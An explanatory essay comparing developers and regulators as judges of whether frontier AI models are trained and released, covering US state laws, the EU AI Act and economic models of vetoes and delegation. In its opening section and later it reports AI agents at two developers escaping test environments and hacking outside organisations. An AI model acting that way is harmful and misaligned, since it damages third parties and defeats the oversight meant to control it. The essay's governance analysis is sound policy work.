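# Regulators or developers: who is the more reliable judge of frontier AI training and release?

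## Who decides today whether a frontier model is trained and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer, and unless someone stops it, the developer also decides when to release the model and to whom. Many arguments about AI governance start from the premise either that the developer, which built the model and knows it best, is the better judge of whether to go ahead, or that an external body is. An external body is any reviewer outside the developer, public or private, and a regulator is a public one with legal powers.

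Legislators need a measurable definition of a frontier model, and California, New York and Illinois all use computing power. A model qualifies if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A fixed number of operations is a rough proxy for being at the frontier, and it will become less accurate. As computing gets cheaper, models far behind the leaders will eventually cross the threshold, and a more efficient training method could leave a dangerous model below it. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

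### The points at which someone could say no

The earliest point at which a frontier model could be stopped is before training, when the developer has money and chips but no model to test. A refusal at that stage would have to rest on forecasts, the planned amount of computing power or the developer's security. During training, which can last months, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model that can be tested, and a worrying result could be grounds for halting the run. After training, the company's staff use the new model for code and research, sometimes well before any customer sees it.

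The state laws use the word "deploy" for public release and define it as making a model available to a third party, except for evaluation. A developer can also limit release to certain users. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose to give access only to a few operators of critical infrastructure, and set aside $100 million so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written that spring, points out that no regulator could have required Anthropic to limit the release, and no government could have stopped it from releasing the model broadly.

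Finally, whether a model can be recalled depends on how the developer released it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. But if it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone may have a copy and nobody can withdraw the model.

AI models can cause harm before they are released. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. An external body with power only over public release would have had no authority over those tests.

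### A scale of powers

External bodies have widely varying powers at these points. The powers, from weakest to strongest, are to receive reports, test, publish findings, delay, veto and recall.

A body that only receives reports depends on what the developer chose to look for and how candidly it reported the results. A body that runs its own tests can catch what the developer missed, but if the findings stay private, the developer can ignore them with few consequences. Publishing the findings makes them harder to ignore, because customers, investors and courts can read them too. A delay holds a model back temporarily, while a veto can permanently stop a training run or release that the developer wants. A veto cannot force a developer to train or release anything. A recall goes further than a veto by withdrawing a product that people already use, but it may come after the damage is done.

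| Power | Who holds it in the US, the UK and the EU, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Receive reports | California's Office of Emergency Services; from January 2027, a New York financial-services office and Illinois's emergency management agency; the European Commission |
| Test | The UK and US testing bodies, with the developer's consent; the European Commission, by legal right |
| Publish findings | The UK and US testing bodies; from 2028, developers in Illinois must publish redacted reports by outside auditors |
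| Delay | The European Commission, by requesting a temporary restriction |
| Veto | The European Commission, by requesting a lasting restriction, with a fine for refusal |
| Recall | The European Commission, by a request with the same penalty behind it |

The scale ranks legal powers, not influence. A developer may hold back a model because a tester with no legal powers found something alarming, and a regulator may have a veto for years without using it.

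### Testers without a veto

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine frontier models, above all for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks. Developers give them access by voluntary agreement, often before release. Neither body has a statutory veto, so developers can go ahead whatever the results. Because access is voluntary, the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, and they know least about any developer that refuses access.

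In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review process for new frontier models. This process is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even so, the US government stopped one release and delayed another that year, without any statute requiring developers to hold a licence.

### The European Union

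The European Commission ranks highest on the scale. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, which gave developers of the most advanced models duties from August 2025 but did not let the Commission enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's guidance, its AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding technical discussions with developers, most of which had signed a voluntary code of practice. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its approval to train or release it.

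If the European Commission has doubts about a model, it can request documents and information under *Article 91* in its online edition of the Act. Refusing is enough to be fined, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also evaluate the model, and *Article 92* provides for independent experts and for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how the Commission selects those experts.

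*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risk, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. News reports describe this as a power to block models, but the article's wording is "may request." Before requesting risk reduction, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole Union. Oddly, the article doesn't attach this condition to restriction or recall, which are harsher measures but need only be necessary and appropriate.

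A request has force because a developer can be fined for ignoring it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that expected to earn more than that from a release could in principle refuse the request and pay the fine, but it would then be in open conflict with the regulator of a very large market.

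As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing to do so over the escaped agents, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc writes that a spokesperson responded that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Any case may well depend on the stage at which things went wrong, because the Act exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers that. If it doesn't, even the regulator with the strongest powers has little control over a model before its release.

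The Act also doesn't specify how safe a model must be. Before the enforcement powers began, Just Security objected that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance sets how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The Commission can now inspect and dispute a developer's work, but it has no numerical standard to judge that work against, and the developer still decides initially what level of risk is acceptable.

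### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, which results would count as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews all this when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

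Much of what else the law requires is reporting. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It also normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from in-house use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

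SB 53 does not let California stop a release. The developer writes the framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks it or makes misleading statements about it. A developer that set itself a lax standard, published it and kept to it would apparently comply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the basic design because it relies on companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, to manage the risks, while giving government the means to check their claims and building up evidence for later laws. The paper's list of contributors suggests that the pool of experts is small. Since working on the study, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser OpenAI, and another writer the California office that receives the reports.

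New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and the Act gives officials no ground for rejecting a statement because they think the model is dangerous. Illinois has nearly the same registration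 rule, also from January 2027, and neither state can use its rule to judge whether a model is safe.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and that it is the first state law to require an outside audit of frontier developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions.

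The audit covers compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without judging whether the model should be on the market. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because traditional audit firms may lack knowledge of AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

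Commentators disagree about whether states should require more than disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Just Security wants regulators to test models before release and withhold those that pose unacceptable risks. It argues that Anthropic's choices over Mythos looked reasonable, but the next company's might not. Just Security says that pausing only release would leave training and testing alone, but this is also the proposal's weakness, given what happened during testing that summer.

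People on both sides of this disagreement often take for granted how developers and external bodies compare as judges. A developer knows more about its model than any outsider but also has more to gain from releasing it, while an external body has pressures of its own. Which is the more reliable judge of whether a frontier model should be trained and released, and does the answer change when the external body can only block training or release?

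## What "more reliable" means, and why a veto changes the comparison

Advocates and opponents of a government veto argue mostly about incentives, delay and politics, and seldom about who understands frontier models better. Only some of their arguments are relevant to how reliable regulators' or developers' judgement is.

### The case for a veto and the case against it

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for compulsory vetting on behalf of Third Way, a centre-left American think tank. The argument has roughly these steps:

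1. In the wrong hands, frontier models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Testing is voluntary, so a developer can walk away from it at any time.
3. A properly funded independent evaluation would catch the models capable of catastrophic harm.
4. Catching them is worth the delays and mistaken refusals that come with it.
5. Therefore a model that fails the evaluation should not reach the public.

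Sexton states the first two premises outright and makes the third depend on funding. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The fourth premise gets the least support. Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years over a decision while new models appear every few months, that a White House could use the power for reasons other than safety, and that private auditors who depend on developers' fees could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Sexton replies that any predictable process would improve on the improvised decisions of 2026. That may be true, but this reply compares a veto only with erratic government intervention, so it doesn't establish whether a veto is better than no intervention.

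Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from a different premise, that the organisation building a system cannot be the only judge of its safety. They define control as the ability to stop something while stopping still helps. By that definition, outside evaluators who can warn but cannot stop a release have no control. For now, they ask only that developers publish who holds the power to stop a system. They want an outsider to gain that power later, first by contract and then by law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and defends government approval of both training and release.

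At the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, makes the opposing case:

1. A government that can withhold permission will sometimes withhold it for political reasons.
2. Official reviews take far longer than developers take to produce a new model.
3. Attackers who cannot get an American model will use a foreign one.
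4. Voluntary testing already lets the government look for dangerous abilities.
5. Therefore compulsory approval would do more harm than good, and the developer should keep the decision.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) relies mainly on the political premise and on voluntary testing. Loesel supports the political premise with the example of China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. Regulators later turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with both a model's safety and its ideology. The Cato Institute likewise expects an approval agency to punish companies that are out of political favour.

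Castro also argues that AI models are more like publications than drugs, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if the regulator were the better judge.

Neither side's argument depends on its preferred party being the better judge overall. Sexton could grant that developers know their models best. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate models, so he evidently thinks government testers can find things out. They disagree about what should happen when a test goes badly and the developer wants to release anyway.

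### Seeing a risk and deciding how much to accept

A decision-maker can err by letting a harmful model through (a false approval) or by stopping or delaying a safe one (a false refusal). Reliability means making these errors rarely, with each weighted by how serious its consequences are. It requires both the ability to tell dangerous models from safe ones and the separate ability to choose a sensible release threshold, which is the highest probability of serious harm at which one still approves.

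Two companies can have similar test results and still apply different thresholds, and better tests would not show them where to set those thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's safety framework had a threshold for cyberattack skills, so the company classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, so the stronger result triggered nothing under it, and Anthropic decided separately to restrict Mythos.

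A little arithmetic gives a way to place it. Suppose a safe release brings society a benefit B, a harmful release brings a loss L, and withholding the model brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, releasing it is worth on average

(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive as long as p is below

B / (B + L).

That fraction is the release threshold. With B = 1 and L = 10 it is 1/11, so society should stop any model whose risk is above about 9 percent.

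Now suppose the developer collects the whole benefit but bears only 2 of the 10 units of loss, while strangers bear the other 8. The developer's threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. If a model has a 20 percent risk, releasing it is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to society and 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 to the developer. The developer would release it even if it knew the risk exactly.

Economists have built the same divergence into fuller models. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. If outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, the socially best level of deployment is either the same as the level the firm chooses or lower. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm's spending on checking its AI agents depends on its liability for their failures, and falls towards the minimum as liability approaches zero.

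The divergence depends on assuming that the developer receives the whole benefit, but users, patients and other companies gain from a good model too. If the developer received only 0.2 of the benefit while bearing 2 of the loss, its threshold would be 0.2/2.2, which is 9 percent again, and with an even smaller share of the benefit it would be too cautious. So a developer takes too much risk only if its share of the losses is smaller than its share of the benefits. That is debatable for ordinary product faults but very likely for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

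An external body can have a bad threshold too. The public blames officials for disasters and seldom thanks them for useful products. An official who counted the full loss but only a fifth of the benefit would have a threshold of 0.2/10.2, about 2 percent. That official would block a model with a 5 percent risk, although releasing it would have an expected value to society of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

If the developer's threshold is the whole problem, a legislature could correct it without appointing a second judge, by making the developer pay for more of the harm. In the example, full liability would bring its threshold down to society's 9 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competition makes this more important. In its model of two companies racing to deploy a very powerful system, both suffer equally from a catastrophe whichever of them causes it.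 The loss therefore cancels out when a company compares going first with letting its rival go first. A liability that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe system does not cancel. The smallest prize worth racing for becomes

(I + (1 − π)D) / (π(1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, D the private liability and S the share of the prize left for the rival. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0.2, a liability of 5 doubles that prize from about 2.1 to about 4.2. The company would have to post the money before deployment, since after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay.

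The two abilities also need not belong to the same institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that independent testers evaluate a model and a regulator decide whether the results are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, divides the work similarly. As Sexton explains, a licensed private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. But Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

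### When both have to agree

Replacing the developer with an external body as the decision-maker would help only if the body were more reliable. A body with a veto doesn't have to meet that standard. It reviews only the models the developer wants to release, and a release needs approval from both, so the body can improve the outcome by catching some of what the developer missed, even if it would do badly on its own.

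Let q be the share of developer-approved models that are harmful. The body stops a share s of these and, by mistake, a share f of the safe ones. For each model it reviews, it prevents an average loss of qsL and gives up an average benefit of (1 − q)fB. The veto therefore pays when

qsL > (1 − q)fB

or, rearranged, when

s/f > (1 − q)B / (qL).

If 2 percent of approved models are harmful, with B = 1 and L = 10 as before, the right-hand side is 0.98/0.2 = 4.9. The body has to be about five times as likely to stop a harmful model as a safe one. A body that stops 50 percent of the harmful models and 5 percent of the safe ones gains 0.100 − 0.049 = 0.051 per model, about a twentieth of the benefit of a safe release. One that stops 30 percent of the harmful models and 10 percent of the safe ones loses 0.098 − 0.060 = 0.038 per model. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real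 ones.

An example with 1,000 candidate models, 90 of them harmful, shows how a worse judge can help. The developer stops 72 of the harmful models and only 28 of the 910 safe ones, so it approves 900 models, of which 18, or 2 percent, are harmful. The external body stops half the harmful models and 5 percent of the safe ones.

| Who decides | Safe models released | Harmful models released | Net benefit |
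|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 882 | 18 | 702 |
| External body alone | about 865 | 45 | about 415 |
| Both must approve | about 838 | 9 | about 748 |

The body is the worse judge here, because it catches fewer harmful models than the developer does and stops more safe ones. Putting it in charge would be a serious mistake, but giving it a veto raises the net benefit from 702 to about 748. Showing that developers are the better judges is therefore not enough to rule out a veto.

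The same condition applies to a veto over training, but a reviewer will probably find it harder to meet without a model to test. If the reviewer could stop only 20 percent of harmful projects while also stopping 10 percent of safe ones, the ratio would be 2, well short of 4.9. But a refusal at that stage saves the cost of training and can prevent harm during testing, such as the escapes in the summer of 2026.

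### How the gain disappears

The table assumes that the body is as good at spotting the harmful models the developer missed as it is at spotting harmful models in general. That is generous, because the developer has already caught the easy cases. If the body runs the same tests, hires people with the same training and relies on what the developer chooses to tell it, it will tend to miss the same models. If that lowers the share of harmful models it stops to 10 percent, with mistaken refusals still at 5 percent, the veto loses 0.029 per model.

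There is some reason to expect such shared blind spots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block a bad result. It also cites evidence that assessors who can see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access. Only a handful of organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous outside evaluation, so a government that wanted an independent assessor might end up hiring one that developers already use.

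A veto can also lead the developer to check less carefully because someone else will look, which might raise q from 2 to 4 percent. With the better of the two reviewers, each developer-approved model would then be worth 0.712 on average, compared with 0.78 when the developer was careful and there was no veto. The reviewer would still catch half of the harmful models that reach it, so its own record would look excellent. The veto's whole gain is lost once q reaches about 2.9 percent.

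The political scientist Scott Sagan described these effects in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which examines whether more guards make nuclear facilities safer. Extra guards can backfire by failing in the same way as the others, by leaving the work to one another, or by making everyone feel safe enough to take greater risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation of guards is weak evidence about AI companies, but it shows that an extra check can make a system worse even if nobody acts in bad faith.

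A first judge can be right to be less strict when later checks are thorough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. A frontier developer could reason the same way only if the later check were equally thorough, and a single review before release is far less thorough than the full sequence of drug trials.

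The developer might also become more careful, because a refusal would be expensive and embarrassing. If q fell to 1 percent, the average value per model would be about 0.89, well above the original 0.78. Almost none of that gain would come from the models the body stopped, because the benefit of those stops would barely offset the harm of mistaken refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related point when they warn against using the number of stops as a score, and prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A reviewer that never stops a model may be useless, or it may be deterring developers from submitting dangerous ones.

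The same arithmetic can account for Castro's objection about delay. A review delays every safe model, including those it passes. With the better reviewer, the gain of 0.051 disappears once delay reduces the benefit of each safe release by about 5.5 percent. If a model is useful for one year before a successor replaces it, that is a delay of about three weeks. Castro points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. But review time matters only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. Loesel suggests that developers could give CAISI their models a few weeks before release, and tests that run while the company prepares its launch need not delay it.

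Even a small share of political refusals does a lot of damage, because they have nothing to do with risk. If a government blocks one model in twenty for political reasons, on top of the better reviewer's honest decisions, the gain falls from 0.051 to 0.009. At one in ten, the veto does more harm than good. Loesel and Castro therefore need to show only that officials would abuse the power fairly often, not that they usually would.

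### Approval in series and in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one of several people can approve it independently.

Suppose each of two judges approves 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of harmful ones, and they err independently. If both must approve a model, 81 percent of safe models and 9 percent of harmful ones get through. If either can approve it alone, the figures are 99 percent and 51 percent. Which rule is better depends on how common harmful models are and how much harm they do. If releasing a safe model brings a benefit of B = 1 and releasing a harmful one brings a loss of L = 10, requiring both approvals is better when more than about 4 percent of candidates are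 harmful. With L = 1, that threshold rises to 30 percent. This is why it makes sense to require more approvals for a nuclear plant than for a restaurant app.

*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that either pure form is usually suboptimal. Three such judges deciding by majority would let through 97 percent of the safe models and 22 percent of the harmful ones, which is better than a single judge on both counts. A veto may therefore be better held by a panel than by one official.

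Rival developers already work in parallel. If five companies have built models with the same dangerous ability, it reaches the public as soon as one of them decides that release is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone wants only the common good. In their model each of N agents estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

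1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an agent's error is below x. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a single agent acts wrongly 16 percent of the time. With four agents the probability that someone does so is about half, and with five it is 58 percent. The most optimistic estimate decides, and the more people estimate, the more optimistic it gets.

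Liability would not fix this problem, which is different from the developer's failure to count other people's losses. Even a developer that cared only about the public should be more cautious than its own estimate suggests if several rivals could release the same thing. Under the assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues, an agent should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least 0.54 when there are two agents, and at least 1 when there are four.

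They also show that giving the decision to one member of the group removes the bias, even if that member is chosen arbitrarily. In their example, the tallest member decides. That person has no special skill but may overestimate or underestimate an initiative's value, whereas the most optimistic of five people nearly always overestimates it. A single regulator with a veto over all five developers would have a similar effect. If its errors were just like theirs, the harmful initiative above would go ahead about 9 percent of the time instead of 58. But the regulator would also stop 16 percent of initiatives as beneficial as this one is harmful, nearly all of which some developer would otherwise have launched.

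The curse also applies to vetoes, but in the opposite direction. When any one of several parties can spoil a project, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. The paper's examples include the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Armstrong concludes that those who can block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits, just as those who can launch one should lower theirs.

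A developer that sells in many countries might eventually face several such bodies. If each stopped half of the harmful models and 5 percent of the safe ones, independently of the others, one veto would gain 0.051 per model. Two together would gain barely more, at 0.054, and three together would gain less than one alone, at 0.035.

A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might not have made history go better, though they suspect that people remember the successes more readily than the failures. Semmelweis could try hand-washing on a hospital ward and count the deaths, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if the decision turns out to be wrong.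 Armstrong thinks that institutions usually keep the curse in check. He thinks it matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he placed future AI in all three categories.

Foreign developers can also supply substitutes for any model that an American regulator stops. Castro infers that a veto would burden American companies without keeping dangerous abilities from determined attackers. This follows only if foreign models replace the lost dangers more readily than the lost benefits. If they replaced both equally, the harm prevented by the veto and the benefit lost to it would shrink in the same proportion, and a worthwhile veto would remain worthwhile. Castro's condition is plausible for cybercrime, since a criminal will use a foreign model that a hospital would avoid. But with the better reviewer, even if foreign models replaced none of the lost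 benefit, they would have to replace just over half of the prevented harm before the veto stopped being worthwhile.

### Estimating the probability and the size of harm

Both formulas require estimates of how often approved models turn out harmful and how bad the harm is. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their dollar results are proportional to their starting figure for the world's annual cybercrime damage, which was $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They put the added harm from public access to the most capable models at $67.9 billion a year, assuming that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support any number.

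A tenfold range for L is enough to change whether a veto is worth having. If L were 2 instead of 10, the ratio a reviewer needs would be 24.5, and neither of the two reviewers above would be worth having. Both would be if L were 20, because the ratio needed would fall to 2.45. Some conclusions do hold across a whole range. Anterola and colleagues compared their estimates with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, and public access exceeded it throughout. They still present their method as a way to set and audit thresholds, and leave the decision on release to a fuller assessment.

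The other quantities are no easier to determine. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on some of the gravest risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and call for more research on how to combine the existing evidence. Mistaken refusals are especially hard to count, because nobody finds out whether an unreleased model would have been safe. There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk like the one in aviation, where the regulator sets an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

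People who disagree about a veto may therefore be disagreeing mainly about L. Some insiders think L is enormous. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If 2 percent of approved models are harmful and L is above 49, approved models do more harm than good on average, and even a reviewer who refused them at random would help. If L is below 4.9 at the same 2 percent rate, even a reviewer ten times as likely to stop a harmful model as a safe one would do more harm than good.

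## Whether the less informed party should keep the last word

An external body with a veto improves on the developer's decisions only if it stops harmful models much more often than safe ones. That is hard for a body that knows mainly what the developer tells it. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives risk summaries written by the developers. Economists have studied this problem for more than forty years, mostly for companies and legislatures. In their models, a principal, who has the right to decide, depends on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can hear the agent's advice and then decide, hand the decision to the agent, or let the agent decide subject to a veto.

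### Why a biased expert gives vague advice

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an agent who can give any advice without penalty to a principal who cannot check it. To apply their model to a release, suppose the right amount of access to a new model lies between 0 (nobody) and 1 (everybody), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the right value. The regulator wants that much access and the developer wants b more, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the access it wants and the access that results. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, notes that economists have used this mathematical setup extensively.

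Suppose the bias b is 0.1, so the developer wants the regulator to choose a value 0.1 higher than its model merits. If the regulator took reports at face value, a developer whose model merited 0.5 would report 0.6. A regulator that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the developer would then report 0.7. Precise reports therefore can't remain credible, though vague ones can. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the agent in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3, and the regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is at 0.3 because a developer whose model merits exactly that would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

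By the same reasoning, each range is 4b wider than the one below it, so N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At most seven ranges fit when the bias is 0.01, but only one fits when it is 0.25 or more, and the regulator then learns nothing from the developer's report.

### Handing over the decision

A regulator could avoid this loss of information by letting the developer decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal does better to delegate than to listen and decide, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, delegation always produces b too much access, so it costs the regulator b². Keeping the decision costs on average

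1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the regulator would lose if the N ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because their widths differ. With a bias of 0.1, the regulator loses 0.031 by keeping the decision and 0.010 by delegating it. With a bias of 0.3, the regulator learns nothing, chooses 0.5 every time and loses 0.083, but delegating is slightly worse at 0.090. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.29, the regulator learns nothing from the developer's advice but should still let the developer decide.

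Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal, here the regulator, worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme, even though the principal can always choose not to use the veto. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, explain that a veto combines the drawbacks of the other two arrangements. The agent still gets more than the principal would like, as under delegation, but also disguises what it knows to avoid a refusal. They strengthened Dessein's result by proving that no equilibrium in that setting reveals more than the one Dessein used for the comparison.

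To apply their conditions to the release example, suppose a refusal means no access at all and the bias is again 0.1. A regulator that knew a model merited 0.05 would refuse a request for 0.15, because 0.15 is further from 0.05 than zero is. The developer therefore has to hide how dangerous such a model is. In the equilibrium where developers conceal least, those whose models merit less than 0.1 all ask for 0.1, and those whose models merit between 0.1 and 0.2 all ask for 0.3. Above 0.2, each asks for 0.1 more than its model merits. The regulator approves all these requests and loses 0.0107 on average, against 0.0100 if it had no veto. The veto restrains the release of the most dangerous models, but developers of slightly safer ones exaggerate more than they would without it, and the loss from that extra exaggeration exceeds the gain from the restraint.

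### When the veto comes out ahead

That result does not hold in every model. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) presents a model in which a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of bias, provided that the veto makes the agent drop low-quality projects it would otherwise carry out and that such projects are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the crucial difference between Marino's model and Dessein's is how likely good and bad projects are in each. Other economists had suggested that the two disagree because they assume different consequences of a refusal. In the release example, the veto would also beat delegation if AI models that merit less than 0.1 were more than twice as common as those that merit between 0.1 and 0.2.

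What happens after a refusal still matters, and a legislature can choose it. Mylovanov proves that, under fairly general conditions, a veto with a well-chosen default can match the outcome of any other arrangement. In the release example, the default should be access of 1 − b, so a developer that asks for more gets only that much. The regulator's average loss then falls to b² − 4b³/3, which is 0.0087 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.054 at 0.3. Both losses are lower than those from listening or delegating. For a frontier model, such a default might be release to vetted customers only.

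Mylovanov also finds that the principal should have almost no other choice once the proposal arrives. A principal with several options would use them to correct the agent's bias each time, and the agent would respond by revealing less. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) find that a principal who rules out some decisions in advance gets better information, and can do better than by delegating. By this reasoning, developers could be less forthcoming with the European Commission, which can choose among reducing a risk, restricting a model and recalling it, than they would be if it had only a single fixed penalty.

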